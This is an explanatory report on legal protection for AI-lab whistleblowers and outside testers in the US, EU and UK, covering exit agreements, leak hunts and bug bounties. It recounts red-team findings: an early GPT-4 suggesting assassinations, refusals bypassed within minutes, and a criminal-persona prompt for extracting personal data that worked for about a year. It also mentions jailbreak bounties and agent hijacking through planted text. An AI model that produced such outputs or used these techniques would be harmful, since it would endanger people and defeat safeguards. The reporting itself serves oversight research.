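The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed by Congress, would make an employee's protection depend much less on where she worked. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 as S.1792, with co-sponsors from both parties. The House has a matching bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Grassley said too many people working in AI feel unable to speak up when they see something wrong.

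The bill protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Congress has used almost the same phrase for decades to protect federal employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe, which makes it considerably broader than the standard in SB 53. The bill also covers reports of violations of federal law connected with AI.

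Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) describe the rest of the scheme in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Current and former employees and independent contractors could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. They could also report to a supervisor, or to another employee who they believe has authority to investigate or end the misconduct. An employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers the costs of the case. Employees would generally have six years to file a claim, compared with 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley.

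An employer could not enforce an arbitration clause signed before the dispute arose, a protection that California has been unable to give by itself.

The evaluator sent her email to the right people under this bill, since the general counsel has authority to investigate. Its subject could be a problem, because the rule her company has probably broken is in SB 53, a state law, and the bill covers only breaches of federal law. She would have to rely on the bill's coverage of reports about danger, which unusually requires the report to concern a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger.

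Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove this phrase. They argue that no other federal whistleblower law has it, and that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had dealt with it badly. The company could cite almost any response as a defence. The evaluator's position is harder still because she is writing to the chief executive for the first time. She could argue that her manager had already responded by refusing to move the date. But if the chief executive asked someone to look into her concern and then fired her, the company could say that it had responded appropriately.

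The condition is a poor way to encourage companies to fix a problem before anyone takes it to the government, though that aim has some merit. The bill forbids punishing the person who pointed out a danger but doesn't penalise the company for the danger itself, and a company that responded well has no need to punish that person.

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to:

- cover violations of state AI laws, and protect reports to state regulators;
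- presume retaliation if an employer acts within 90 days of a report;
- treat threats to a worker's immigration status as retaliation;
- allow fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation;
- protect public disclosure if other routes have failed or would be futile, or if a serious danger is imminent.

California already has a 90-day presumption, and the visa amendment would directly address the evaluator's greatest weakness. The proposed fine is much more ambitious. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, it could reach $50 million per violation, 5,000 times California's penalty. The analysis comes from organisations that campaign for whistleblowers, so it is best read as their opening position. They support the bill even without these changes. According to Sayidali and colleagues, another gap is that neither this bill nor its rivals clearly cover a company that takes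 back an employee's shares.

### The defence bill and rival drafts

In June 2026, after the bill had been pending for a year, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes a version of that act every year, so members often attach proposals that would struggle to get a vote alone. Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of becoming law. They also said it extended the protections to contractors, though the July analysis, which all three had helped write, found that the original bill covered contractors too.

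Filing an amendment achieves little by itself. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June lists a series of amendments to the defence bill that senators had submitted and that were "ordered to lie on the table", which means each waits until someone calls it up. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill the House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet voted on its own text or on the amendment. Negotiators from the two chambers could still have included the amendment in their final agreement.

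That agreement appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Its nine divisions extend well beyond defence to water projects, forests and a final group called "Other Matters". It is unclear whether the AI whistleblower provision survived in any of them. If it did not, the proposal will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

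Other bills could also carry whistleblower protections. The Great American AI Act, a wide-ranging bipartisan draft, has a whistleblower section that Sayidali and colleagues consider a step forward "to an extent". The FRONTIER Act was waiting for a committee vote in August. Kelley (2026) reported that month, in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. According to Barmann, a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

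### The European Union

The European Union instead added AI to a whistleblower law that already covered subjects from product safety to data protection. Article 87 of its AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. Before then, employees could use the directive for an AI concern only if the problem broke a law the directive already covered.

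The directive protects far more people than SB 53. It covers contractors, volunteers, job applicants, shareholders and directors, as well as colleagues who help with a report and relatives who might face retaliation at work. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Public authorities have the same deadlines, but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases.

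Someone who goes to the press is protected in fewer circumstances. Normally she must first have reported to an authority, either directly or after trying the company, and seen no appropriate action in time. She can go straight to the public if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach or might expose her to retaliation. No American law described here protects public disclosure to this extent.

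Suppose the evaluator worked in Dublin, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have offices. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing one without a biological-weapons test could well be a breach. She could report it before the launch, because the directive covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. If the company dismissed her afterwards, it would have to prove that it had a proper reason unconnected with her report. The directive sets no time limit on this presumption in her favour, whereas California's ends after 90 days.

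Her choice of recipients could be a problem, though, because the directive protects reports made through a company's internal channel, and an email to the chief executive might not count if the company had designated someone else to receive reports. She should copy in the official channel, if only to prevent a dispute over this. Even then, the company could take seven days to acknowledge her warning, and the launch is five days away.

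Her case would be harder if the model had narrowly passed, because the directive covers breaches, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, but not danger alone. She could argue that releasing the model breached the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, which is broad enough to make the argument credible. Member states can also go further than the directive, as Ireland has by covering dangers to any person's health or safety.

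The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblower reports in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted mailbox. Since August 2026, the office has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers encourages them to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against workers who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

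Someone in San Francisco can use the tool too, but she might not be legally protected from retaliation if she does. A European court would be unlikely to decide a dispute over a job in California. SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General and to federal authorities, but not to foreign authorities, and it is uncertain whether a California court would treat the AI Office as a "government agency" under section 1102.5. She would be much safer telling the Attorney General first.

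In November 2025, the Commission also proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The delay would reduce what employees can report about those products, but the duties for general-purpose models are separate.

### Britain

The EU directive does not apply in Britain, so Google DeepMind's London staff rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to general British employment law. Parliament did not write the Act with AI in mind, but it has few of the gaps that affect an evaluator in California.

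To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a failure to comply with a legal obligation and a danger to the health or safety of "any individual". The statute does not set a minimum number of deaths or list particular weapons. An appeal tribunal has interpreted "likely" in the statute to mean more probable than not, but she would only need to believe that people were likely to be put at risk, not that they were likely to die.

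If the evaluator worked for a London developer, her email would very probably qualify. Reporting to an employer is the simplest route under the act, with no extra conditions. The legal obligation doesn't have to be British, so a DeepMind researcher could report that Google was about to break California's SB 53. The evaluator could also report a narrow pass as a danger to health. Tribunals require facts and not just accusations, and an email that names the missing test and quotes the framework supplies them.

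Reporting outside the company is harder. Britain publishes a list of regulators to whom workers can report on particular subjects, but it has no regulator for frontier AI models. A worker who goes to the press must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. It helps if she has already told her employer much the same thing, even in an internal email.

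It would be harder for her to prove why she lost her job than in California. A claim for whistleblowing dismissal succeeds only if the report was the only or main reason for the dismissal, whereas in California it need only have contributed. Employers cannot easily avoid liability by having a manager who knows nothing about the report dismiss the employee. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled for Kamlesh Jhuti, a Royal Mail employee whose line manager had responded to her disclosures by creating a false picture of poor performance. Another manager believed it and dismissed her. The court held that the real reason for her dismissal was the one her line manager had hidden, which was her disclosures.

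Compensation for such a dismissal has no upper limit, and a worker can apply for an order that continues her pay until the full hearing. She must apply within seven days of losing her job, so an evaluator in London would need a lawyer almost at once.

### Broader or narrower protection

The British and New York laws show that a legislature can protect warnings about ordinary dangers in every industry. California deliberately chose not to do this for AI. San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and that the Legislature narrowed this in the first week of September 2025. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Not all the changes favoured companies, since an earlier draft had set the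 threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, not 50.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. Gandhi said that if too many people had protection, a very large number might use it unfairly, and that the group took seriously the companies' fear of losing trade secrets or being dragged into disputes. AI developers have unusually valuable secrets, and LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's weights by hiring someone with access to them. Such a law could also make the public less safe by protecting people who published details of a dangerous capability that others could copy.

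Broad protection also burdens employers. A company must investigate each report, and it may have to defend its reasons if it later dismisses the person who made it. An employee who expects to be dismissed might file a report to gain some legal protection. Legislators have limited these burdens by generally requiring employees to reasonably believe what they report, letting employers dismiss people for unrelated reasons, and requiring only larger companies to run a reporting channel. LawAI considers whistleblower laws minimally burdensome for industry.

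Those who wanted a broader law argue that AI employees shouldn't have less protection than railway workers. According to the Public Press, federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways let employees and contractors report any safety hazard. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that had supported an early draft, said SB 53 required "a crystal ball". Her criticism of the threshold is fair, because even developers cannot say with any confidence how many people a model might help to kill, and an employee worried about her job will assume a court would expect her to know.

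The trade-secret objection applies most strongly to protecting public disclosures, and somewhat to protecting reports to agencies that might mishandle them. It hardly applies to the evaluator's email, which tells two executives something about their own company. California could drop the 50-death threshold for internal reports without putting trade secrets at risk. Companies would face more claims from employees dismissed after complaining, but that would harm them less than losing a model's weights.

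SB 53 also leaves a gap in federal protection unfilled for reports outside the company. Since 2016, federal law has given employees immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity would probably cover an evaluator who sent the Attorney General confidential results to report a skipped or falsified test. If the company had followed every rule and she sent the results because she thought the safety margin was too thin, California might protect her job, but the company could still try to sue her under federal trade-secret law.

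## Confidentiality agreements, equity and leak investigations

An employee with good legal protection may still say nothing because of what she has signed. The evaluator probably signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined. Her share agreement sets out when she earns her equity and when she can sell it. If she leaves, the company may ask her to sign a release giving up her legal claims, perhaps with a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. These agreements don't stop her from emailing her chief executive, but they matter if that achieves nothing and she considers going to a regulator or a newspaper.

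### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the terms. Employees who signed promised not to disparage OpenAI to anyone and accepted liability for all damages if they broke the agreement. They also promised to keep its terms secret "now and forever", so they could not explain why they were keeping quiet.

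OpenAI used equity that departing employees had already earned to pressure them into signing its exit agreement. Kelsey Piper of Vox (2024) obtained a letter telling those with vested shares to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". In two cases the exit documents expired after only seven days. OpenAI told one employee who asked for another week that the deadline was seven days, and warned another who asked for two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity". Employers often pay people to sign a release, but OpenAI offered its departing employees only what they already owned. By Piper's account, most people gave in to the pressure. A former employee who signed the agreement later wrote under the LessWrong post that, according to legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

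Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign the exit agreement. AIWI puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The confidentiality agreement from when he joined still bound him, but he had made no new promise to keep the exit terms secret, so he could describe them publicly.

Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

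Piper then published documents that made these statements harder to believe. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day demand. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity, which allowed that company to cut vested equity to zero for anyone OpenAI dismissed. Altman may not have read the papers, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. Kwon is less likely to have missed the 60-day demand, because the letter stated it in one plain sentence. Vox asked how the clauses had got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

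On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. If so, Kokotajlo never lost his shares. In an apology reported by NBC Los Angeles (2024), the company said the old language "doesn't reflect our values". OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former staff from it, unless the clause also bound the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

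Outsiders could not easily tell who was free to speak. The LessWrong post made a rough estimate, from an incomplete list of former staff, that more than 500 people might have signed. At the time, only five had publicly reported their release. Part of the reason, according to one former employee, was that OpenAI's email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the promise to keep the agreement secret, so this person had to ask human resources for permission to say that they were free. At the end of July, OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, according to Senator Warren's office.

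Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement clauses, though it said it had never tied them to vested equity. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left in 2022, confirmed that he had signed one in return for a cash payment. Anthropic released him from it when he asked. Anthropic now promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage anyone from publicly raising safety concerns about the company, and not to stop people from disclosing that such a clause exists.

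### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees, one worked at Google DeepMind, and one had previously worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

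The signers argued that governments had little oversight of AI companies, so employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. Confidentiality agreements, however, stopped them from raising concerns with anyone "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits;
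- to give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The request to protect people who publish confidential information is the most contentious. The signers accepted that employees should not release secrets unnecessarily, and that they should try a good anonymous process first once one exists. A company could still object that the employee alone would decide when the process had failed, and that publication cannot be undone. The independent organisation would partly answer this, since someone outside the company could judge whether a concern had been heard properly.

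Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The company pointed to its anonymous hotline and to a safety committee led by board members and its own safety leaders. The hotline partly provided the anonymous channel the signers wanted, but it belonged to the company. Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Axios.

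Companies have since relaxed non-disparagement terms more than confidentiality terms. Anthropic's promise covers criticism, but an employee who published unreleased test results could still breach a confidentiality agreement. Confidentiality may be the bigger constraint. A former OpenAI employee who now works at the evaluation organisation METR commented on the LessWrong post that a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information, because confidentiality agreements already forbid criticism based on inside information. The commenter said informal pressure also mattered, such as a lab becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues.

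### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with employees. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported the allegation that the agreements had barred employees from telling the SEC about securities violations. Senator Warren's office quoted other alleged terms that required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for reporting. In big cases, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects.

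Transformer reported that OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators. The company also told senators that its employee handbook let staff report to any government agency. Warren and her colleague asked which document would govern if the handbook and an employment agreement conflicted. The question matters because a worried employee is more likely to look at the contract she signed than at a handbook.

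The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. It usually investigates in private, so an outsider can't tell whether it dropped the matter, is still working on it or never opened an investigation.

The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such contact, or threatening to, breaks the rule. The SEC doesn't have to show that anyone stayed silent. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss the investigations without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no employee who had stayed silent because of the promise.

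The rule covers private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards, a term that whistleblowers alleged was also in OpenAI's agreements. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in its 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. The SEC has continued to bring them under new leadership, and Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) lists fines for employment agreements that discouraged whistleblowing. If OpenAI's agreements contained the terms the whistleblowers alleged, their complaint had good precedents.

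Rule 21F-17 would do little for the evaluator, because it protects only communication with the SEC about securities. California law covers much of what the rule leaves out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered safety staff from making the reports the act protects, and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code bars companies from having rules that prevent employees from reporting violations of law to the government. Her confidentiality agreement therefore cannot lawfully stop her from telling the California Attorney General that her company skipped a required test.

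According to Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in March 2026 that sweeping non-disclosure agreements deter people from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know that they are. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to authorise penalties for AI companies that impose such terms, like those the SEC can already impose. The pending federal bills would only make the terms unenforceable. The case for penalties seems right, because a company has little reason to remove an unlawful clause if the worst that can happen is that a judge ignores it. An honest employer would lose almost nothing by adding a plain sentence near the top of every confidentiality agreement telling employees that they may report to any government agency.

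### Equity and company-run share sales

An employee of a listed company can usually sell vested shares on the stock market. At a private company, she generally has to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises and may limit to people it chooses. Her first chance to sell can come years after she joins.

OpenAI used this power when its first threat failed. Piper describes a former employee who declined to sign the exit agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his equity and told him instead that, unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would have kept his shares but had no practical way to sell them, so Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity could be true and still offer him little reassurance.

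OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change. Piper wanted a firmer commitment that OpenAI would not exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. A former employee commented on the LessWrong post that OpenAI had not let them donate their equity or give it to a colleague, so they had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 per cent of it later.

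Suppose the evaluator holds $400,000 of vested shares and $600,000 of unvested shares. If the company dismisses her, she loses the $600,000. If it can also exclude her from tender offers, she may be unable to sell the other $400,000 until the company goes public or is acquired. Her share agreement could therefore deter her from sending the email even if nobody threatens her.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a post about his resignation that had more than 115 million views, he warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said he had not seen Anthropic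 compromise on safety to outlast competitors, but was worried about what racing would lead to. His lack of a stake in Anthropic makes both his defence of the company and his worry about racing easier to believe.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 should give the company less control over employees' vested shares, because employees will be able to sell them without a company-run sale once any post-listing restrictions end. OpenAI's employees still depend on company-run sales.

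### How companies look for leakers

AIWI describes an internal OpenAI tool that came to light in February 2026. The company's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news articles containing leaked information with internal communications and work out which employees had had access to that information. AIWI compiled the account from public sources and did not ask the companies in its collection for comment.

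Security teams have always started with a list of who saw a document, and a language model lets them search far more material. But access to information does not prove that someone leaked it, and a person who raised a concern internally can become the first suspect when the same concern appears in the press. Suppose a newspaper reports the missing biological test a week after the evaluator's email. She would be on any list of people who knew about it, and her email would probably put her at the top, even if a colleague had spoken to the reporter. Such an inquiry can lead to dismissal, as it did in 2026 when OpenAI dismissed three outspoken employees over what it called mishandling of sensitive information.

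A confidential report to a regulator is less likely to set off this kind of search, because there is no published article to prompt it. The company might still learn of the report when the regulator begins asking questions, and could then check its logs to see who had been looking for the test result.

Companies have good reasons for secrecy, including protecting trade secrets and dangerous technical details. Transformer describes executives' fear that protecting whistleblowers could make a company unmanageable. Staff may also be less frank in a safety review if they expect their words to reach the press. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show its complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and now promises to show them to at least 200 people, explaining that some information could be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share widely. Other staff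 still get a version with minimal redactions. The change is sensible for security, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake and makes anyone among them who reports one easier to identify.

These reasons justify looking for someone who gave model weights to a competitor, but not for the author of an anonymous internal complaint. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising someone he had recruited. British regulators fined Staley £642,430, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million. Bank regulators have rules on whistleblowing systems, but employees of an AI developer depend mostly on the company to keep its security team away from their reports.

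### Trade-secret immunity and copied documents

An employee who wants to report outside the company may need to reveal a secret, such as how a model performed on a dangerous task. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code protects her from federal and state trade-secret claims if she discloses the secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. Her only purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she later sues for retaliation, she can also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in court, provided she files it under seal. The immunity does not cover disclosures to a journalist, or to a friend at another AI company who might know whether the test matters.

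Employers must mention this immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that leaves it out can't recover extra damages or legal fees if it sues the employee over trade secrets. This penalty is weak because it matters only if the employer sues. Whistleblower Network News reported that the law firm representing the OpenAI whistleblowers listed this statute among those OpenAI's agreements may have violated.

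Copying documents is riskier than describing them. The statute protects the disclosure of a secret but expressly does not protect unlawful access to material. It also doesn't address breach of contract claims, so an employer can still argue that taking the files broke the confidentiality agreement. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, carried boxes of company documents out of the office and gave them to his lawyer, and Unum sued him. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because Loftus had not yet shown that he took the documents only to report a violation of law. The judge also ordered him to give up the documents while the case continued.

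Courts have sometimes been more lenient towards employees who take documents. Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank then called BofI, copied records and gave some to federal regulators. The bank sued him for breaching his confidentiality agreement. In 2017 a federal judge declined to rule out his defence that public policy protected whistleblowers who took documents, but the defence depended on whether what he took was reasonable. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million on a separate retaliation claim. An employee can't know in advance whether a judge will find the copying reasonable, and the lawsuit may last for years.

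The evaluator can preserve her evidence more safely by noting each record's name, where the company keeps it and what she saw, using only systems that her job lets her use. She can then take those notes to a lawyer in confidence before copying anything. The Attorney General could then demand the records from the company. If she downloads the whole test archive to a personal laptop, she gives the company a reason to dismiss her that is unrelated to the missing test.

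## How outside researchers raise concerns with a developer

Outside researchers need access to a developer's models, which they usually get through a partnership, an invitation or an ordinary account. The developer can end any of these, even though it can't fire the researchers. Campaign groups don't need access, so they are harder to silence, but they have much less information.

| Who | Access they depend on | What binds them | What protects them |
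|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of outside evaluation organisations | Unreleased models, under an agreement with the developer | That agreement and their own employment contract | Whistleblower law, mostly against their own employer |
| Invited testers, some unpaid | A temporary place in a test programme | Programme rules, often with a confidentiality agreement | Whatever the programme promises |
| Academics with ordinary accounts | The public product | Terms of service | Any promise by the company not to sue or suspend them |
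| Campaign groups | Published documents | Usually nothing | Free-speech law |

Anthropic lists METR and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies among its outside evaluators. According to Gitau and colleagues, these arrangements are often unpaid partnerships. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI picks individual testers from applicants and assigns their work, and some of them take part for only five to ten hours a year.

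Suppose the evaluator worked for an outside organisation that normally runs the developer's biological-weapons test, and five days before the launch nobody has sent her the model. She has good reason to suspect that the test hasn't been run, but the company might have run it itself or hired someone else, and she can't search its records to check.

### What Anthropic's forms cover

Outsiders usually raise concerns formally through a disclosure policy, which explains how to report a security flaw, or a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting one. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers technical flaws in the company's websites and systems, such as a misconfigured server. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, to keep the reporter's name private unless the law requires disclosure, and not to sue anyone who follows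 the rules in good faith. In return, researchers must do only what is needed to prove the flaw exists and keep none of the data they find. In May 2026 Anthropic moved these reports to a public bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers.

The policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models and "content issues with model prompts and responses". Someone who finds that a model gives dangerous advice can email a separate safety address, but it is unclear whether the three-day reply and the promise not to sue apply to those reports.

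Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted testers can earn up to $35,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to break its rules across a wide range of requests. The programme concentrates on biological threats. Testers must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's consent to reveal any flaw, even one it has fixed. Secrecy is reasonable for a working method of extracting weapons advice, but the agreement also covers information about the models being tested, so a tester who noticed an unrelated problem would need permission to publish it.

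OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March. For example, it accepts reports that attackers can hijack an AI agent with planted text, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for them. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

None of these forms suits a report of a missing test. They are for reporting product faults that the company's engineers can reproduce and repair, whereas the outside evaluator wants an executive to postpone a launch. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety framework, but describes it as a channel for employees. The evaluator's remaining option is to write to the chief executive, the general counsel or a director. Nobody has promised to answer, but a director who is warned that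 the company may be breaking the law has the same duty not to ignore the warning whether or not it comes from an employee.

### Nathan Labenz and the OpenAI board

The best-documented attempt to use this informal route is Nathan Labenz's. He described it in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* in November 2023, days after the board dismissed Altman. Labenz worked at Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements with AI. In August 2022 OpenAI gave Waymark early access to the model that became GPT-4. Labenz thought OpenAI's staff underestimated the model and asked to join any safety review. They added him to the red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

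The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reported that OpenAI hired 50 academics and experts to test the model over six months. Labenz remembers about 30 participants, of whom only half were active. He worked 80 hours a week for two months without pay.

The first version Labenz tested would help with almost anything. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating people in the field and named them. OpenAI then gave him a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but he got around the refusals within minutes. Labenz told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that OpenAI staff said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

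Labenz supported releasing GPT-4, which he thought was too weak to cause a catastrophe, but he worried about its successors. He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for release and how it would control stronger models. Staff replied that they had a plan but couldn't share it. He warned them that he might have to tell someone more senior.

He then described the model to a few friends in AI safety, who advised him to approach OpenAI's board rather than the press. The director he met had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. She thanked him and promised to look into his concerns. Meanwhile, another tester reported his conversations to OpenAI, and the staff running the programme removed him from it for talking to outsiders. The director later wrote that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally.

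OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account, so Labenz is the only source for its side of these exchanges. He told the story a year later and admitted that his memory of the meeting may have changed with retelling. OpenAI had a fair complaint, because GPT-4 was secret and he had discussed its abilities with people outside the company. But the programme had given him nobody senior to ask. The director also seems to have judged Labenz's reliability partly on the word of the team whose work he was criticising.

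Labenz decided to wait. A few weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards, and he concluded the company was more serious about safety than he had feared. He advised OpenAI to tell future testers more, warning that secrecy might radicalise some of them. By his account, staff agreed they had learned from the first programme and would do some things differently.

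One of his reports went without a fix for about a year. He had written a prompt that openly told GPT-4 to act as a criminal and trick someone into giving up personal information. Each time OpenAI updated the model, he reported that the prompt still worked, and OpenAI thanked him for the feedback. A version released in November 2023 was the first to refuse it, but a subtler wording still worked. Although he was an unpaid tester, he had kept quiet publicly, partly to avoid popularising a crime and partly because OpenAI featured Waymark on its website and he didn't want to damage the relationship.

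### Deadlines and shared reports

Software security researchers have a well-established way to handle a company that acknowledges a report but doesn't act on it. They report the flaw privately, give the company a fixed time to repair it, and then publish. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The delay protects users while the company works on a fix, and the deadline gives the company a reason to finish.

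Anthropic's disclosure policy asks researchers to report issues to the company privately and stay silent until they have written notice from it. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no date after which they can publish without its agreement.

AI flaws are harder to contain than ordinary bugs, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on its rivals' models too. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. They want researchers to fill in a standard AI Flaw Report, which identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names any policy the flaw violates. If the flaw lies in a model's answers, the researcher should also measure how often the bad answer appears.

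A proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every company affected and, after a delay, to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle requests for more time. Researchers would not have to argue with each company about dates, and a company would no longer decide alone how long they must wait. Under the same proposal, developers would also accept anonymous reports and stay in contact with the reporter while they work on a fix, which a plain email address does not easily allow.

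The scheme would have suited Labenz's criminal prompt, which anyone with access to GPT-4 could have tried. It would suit the outside evaluator much less well, because she has nothing to reproduce and even a short period of private notice would probably end after the launch. The launch date is her only useful deadline, so her letter should state it in the first line.

### Promises not to sue or suspend

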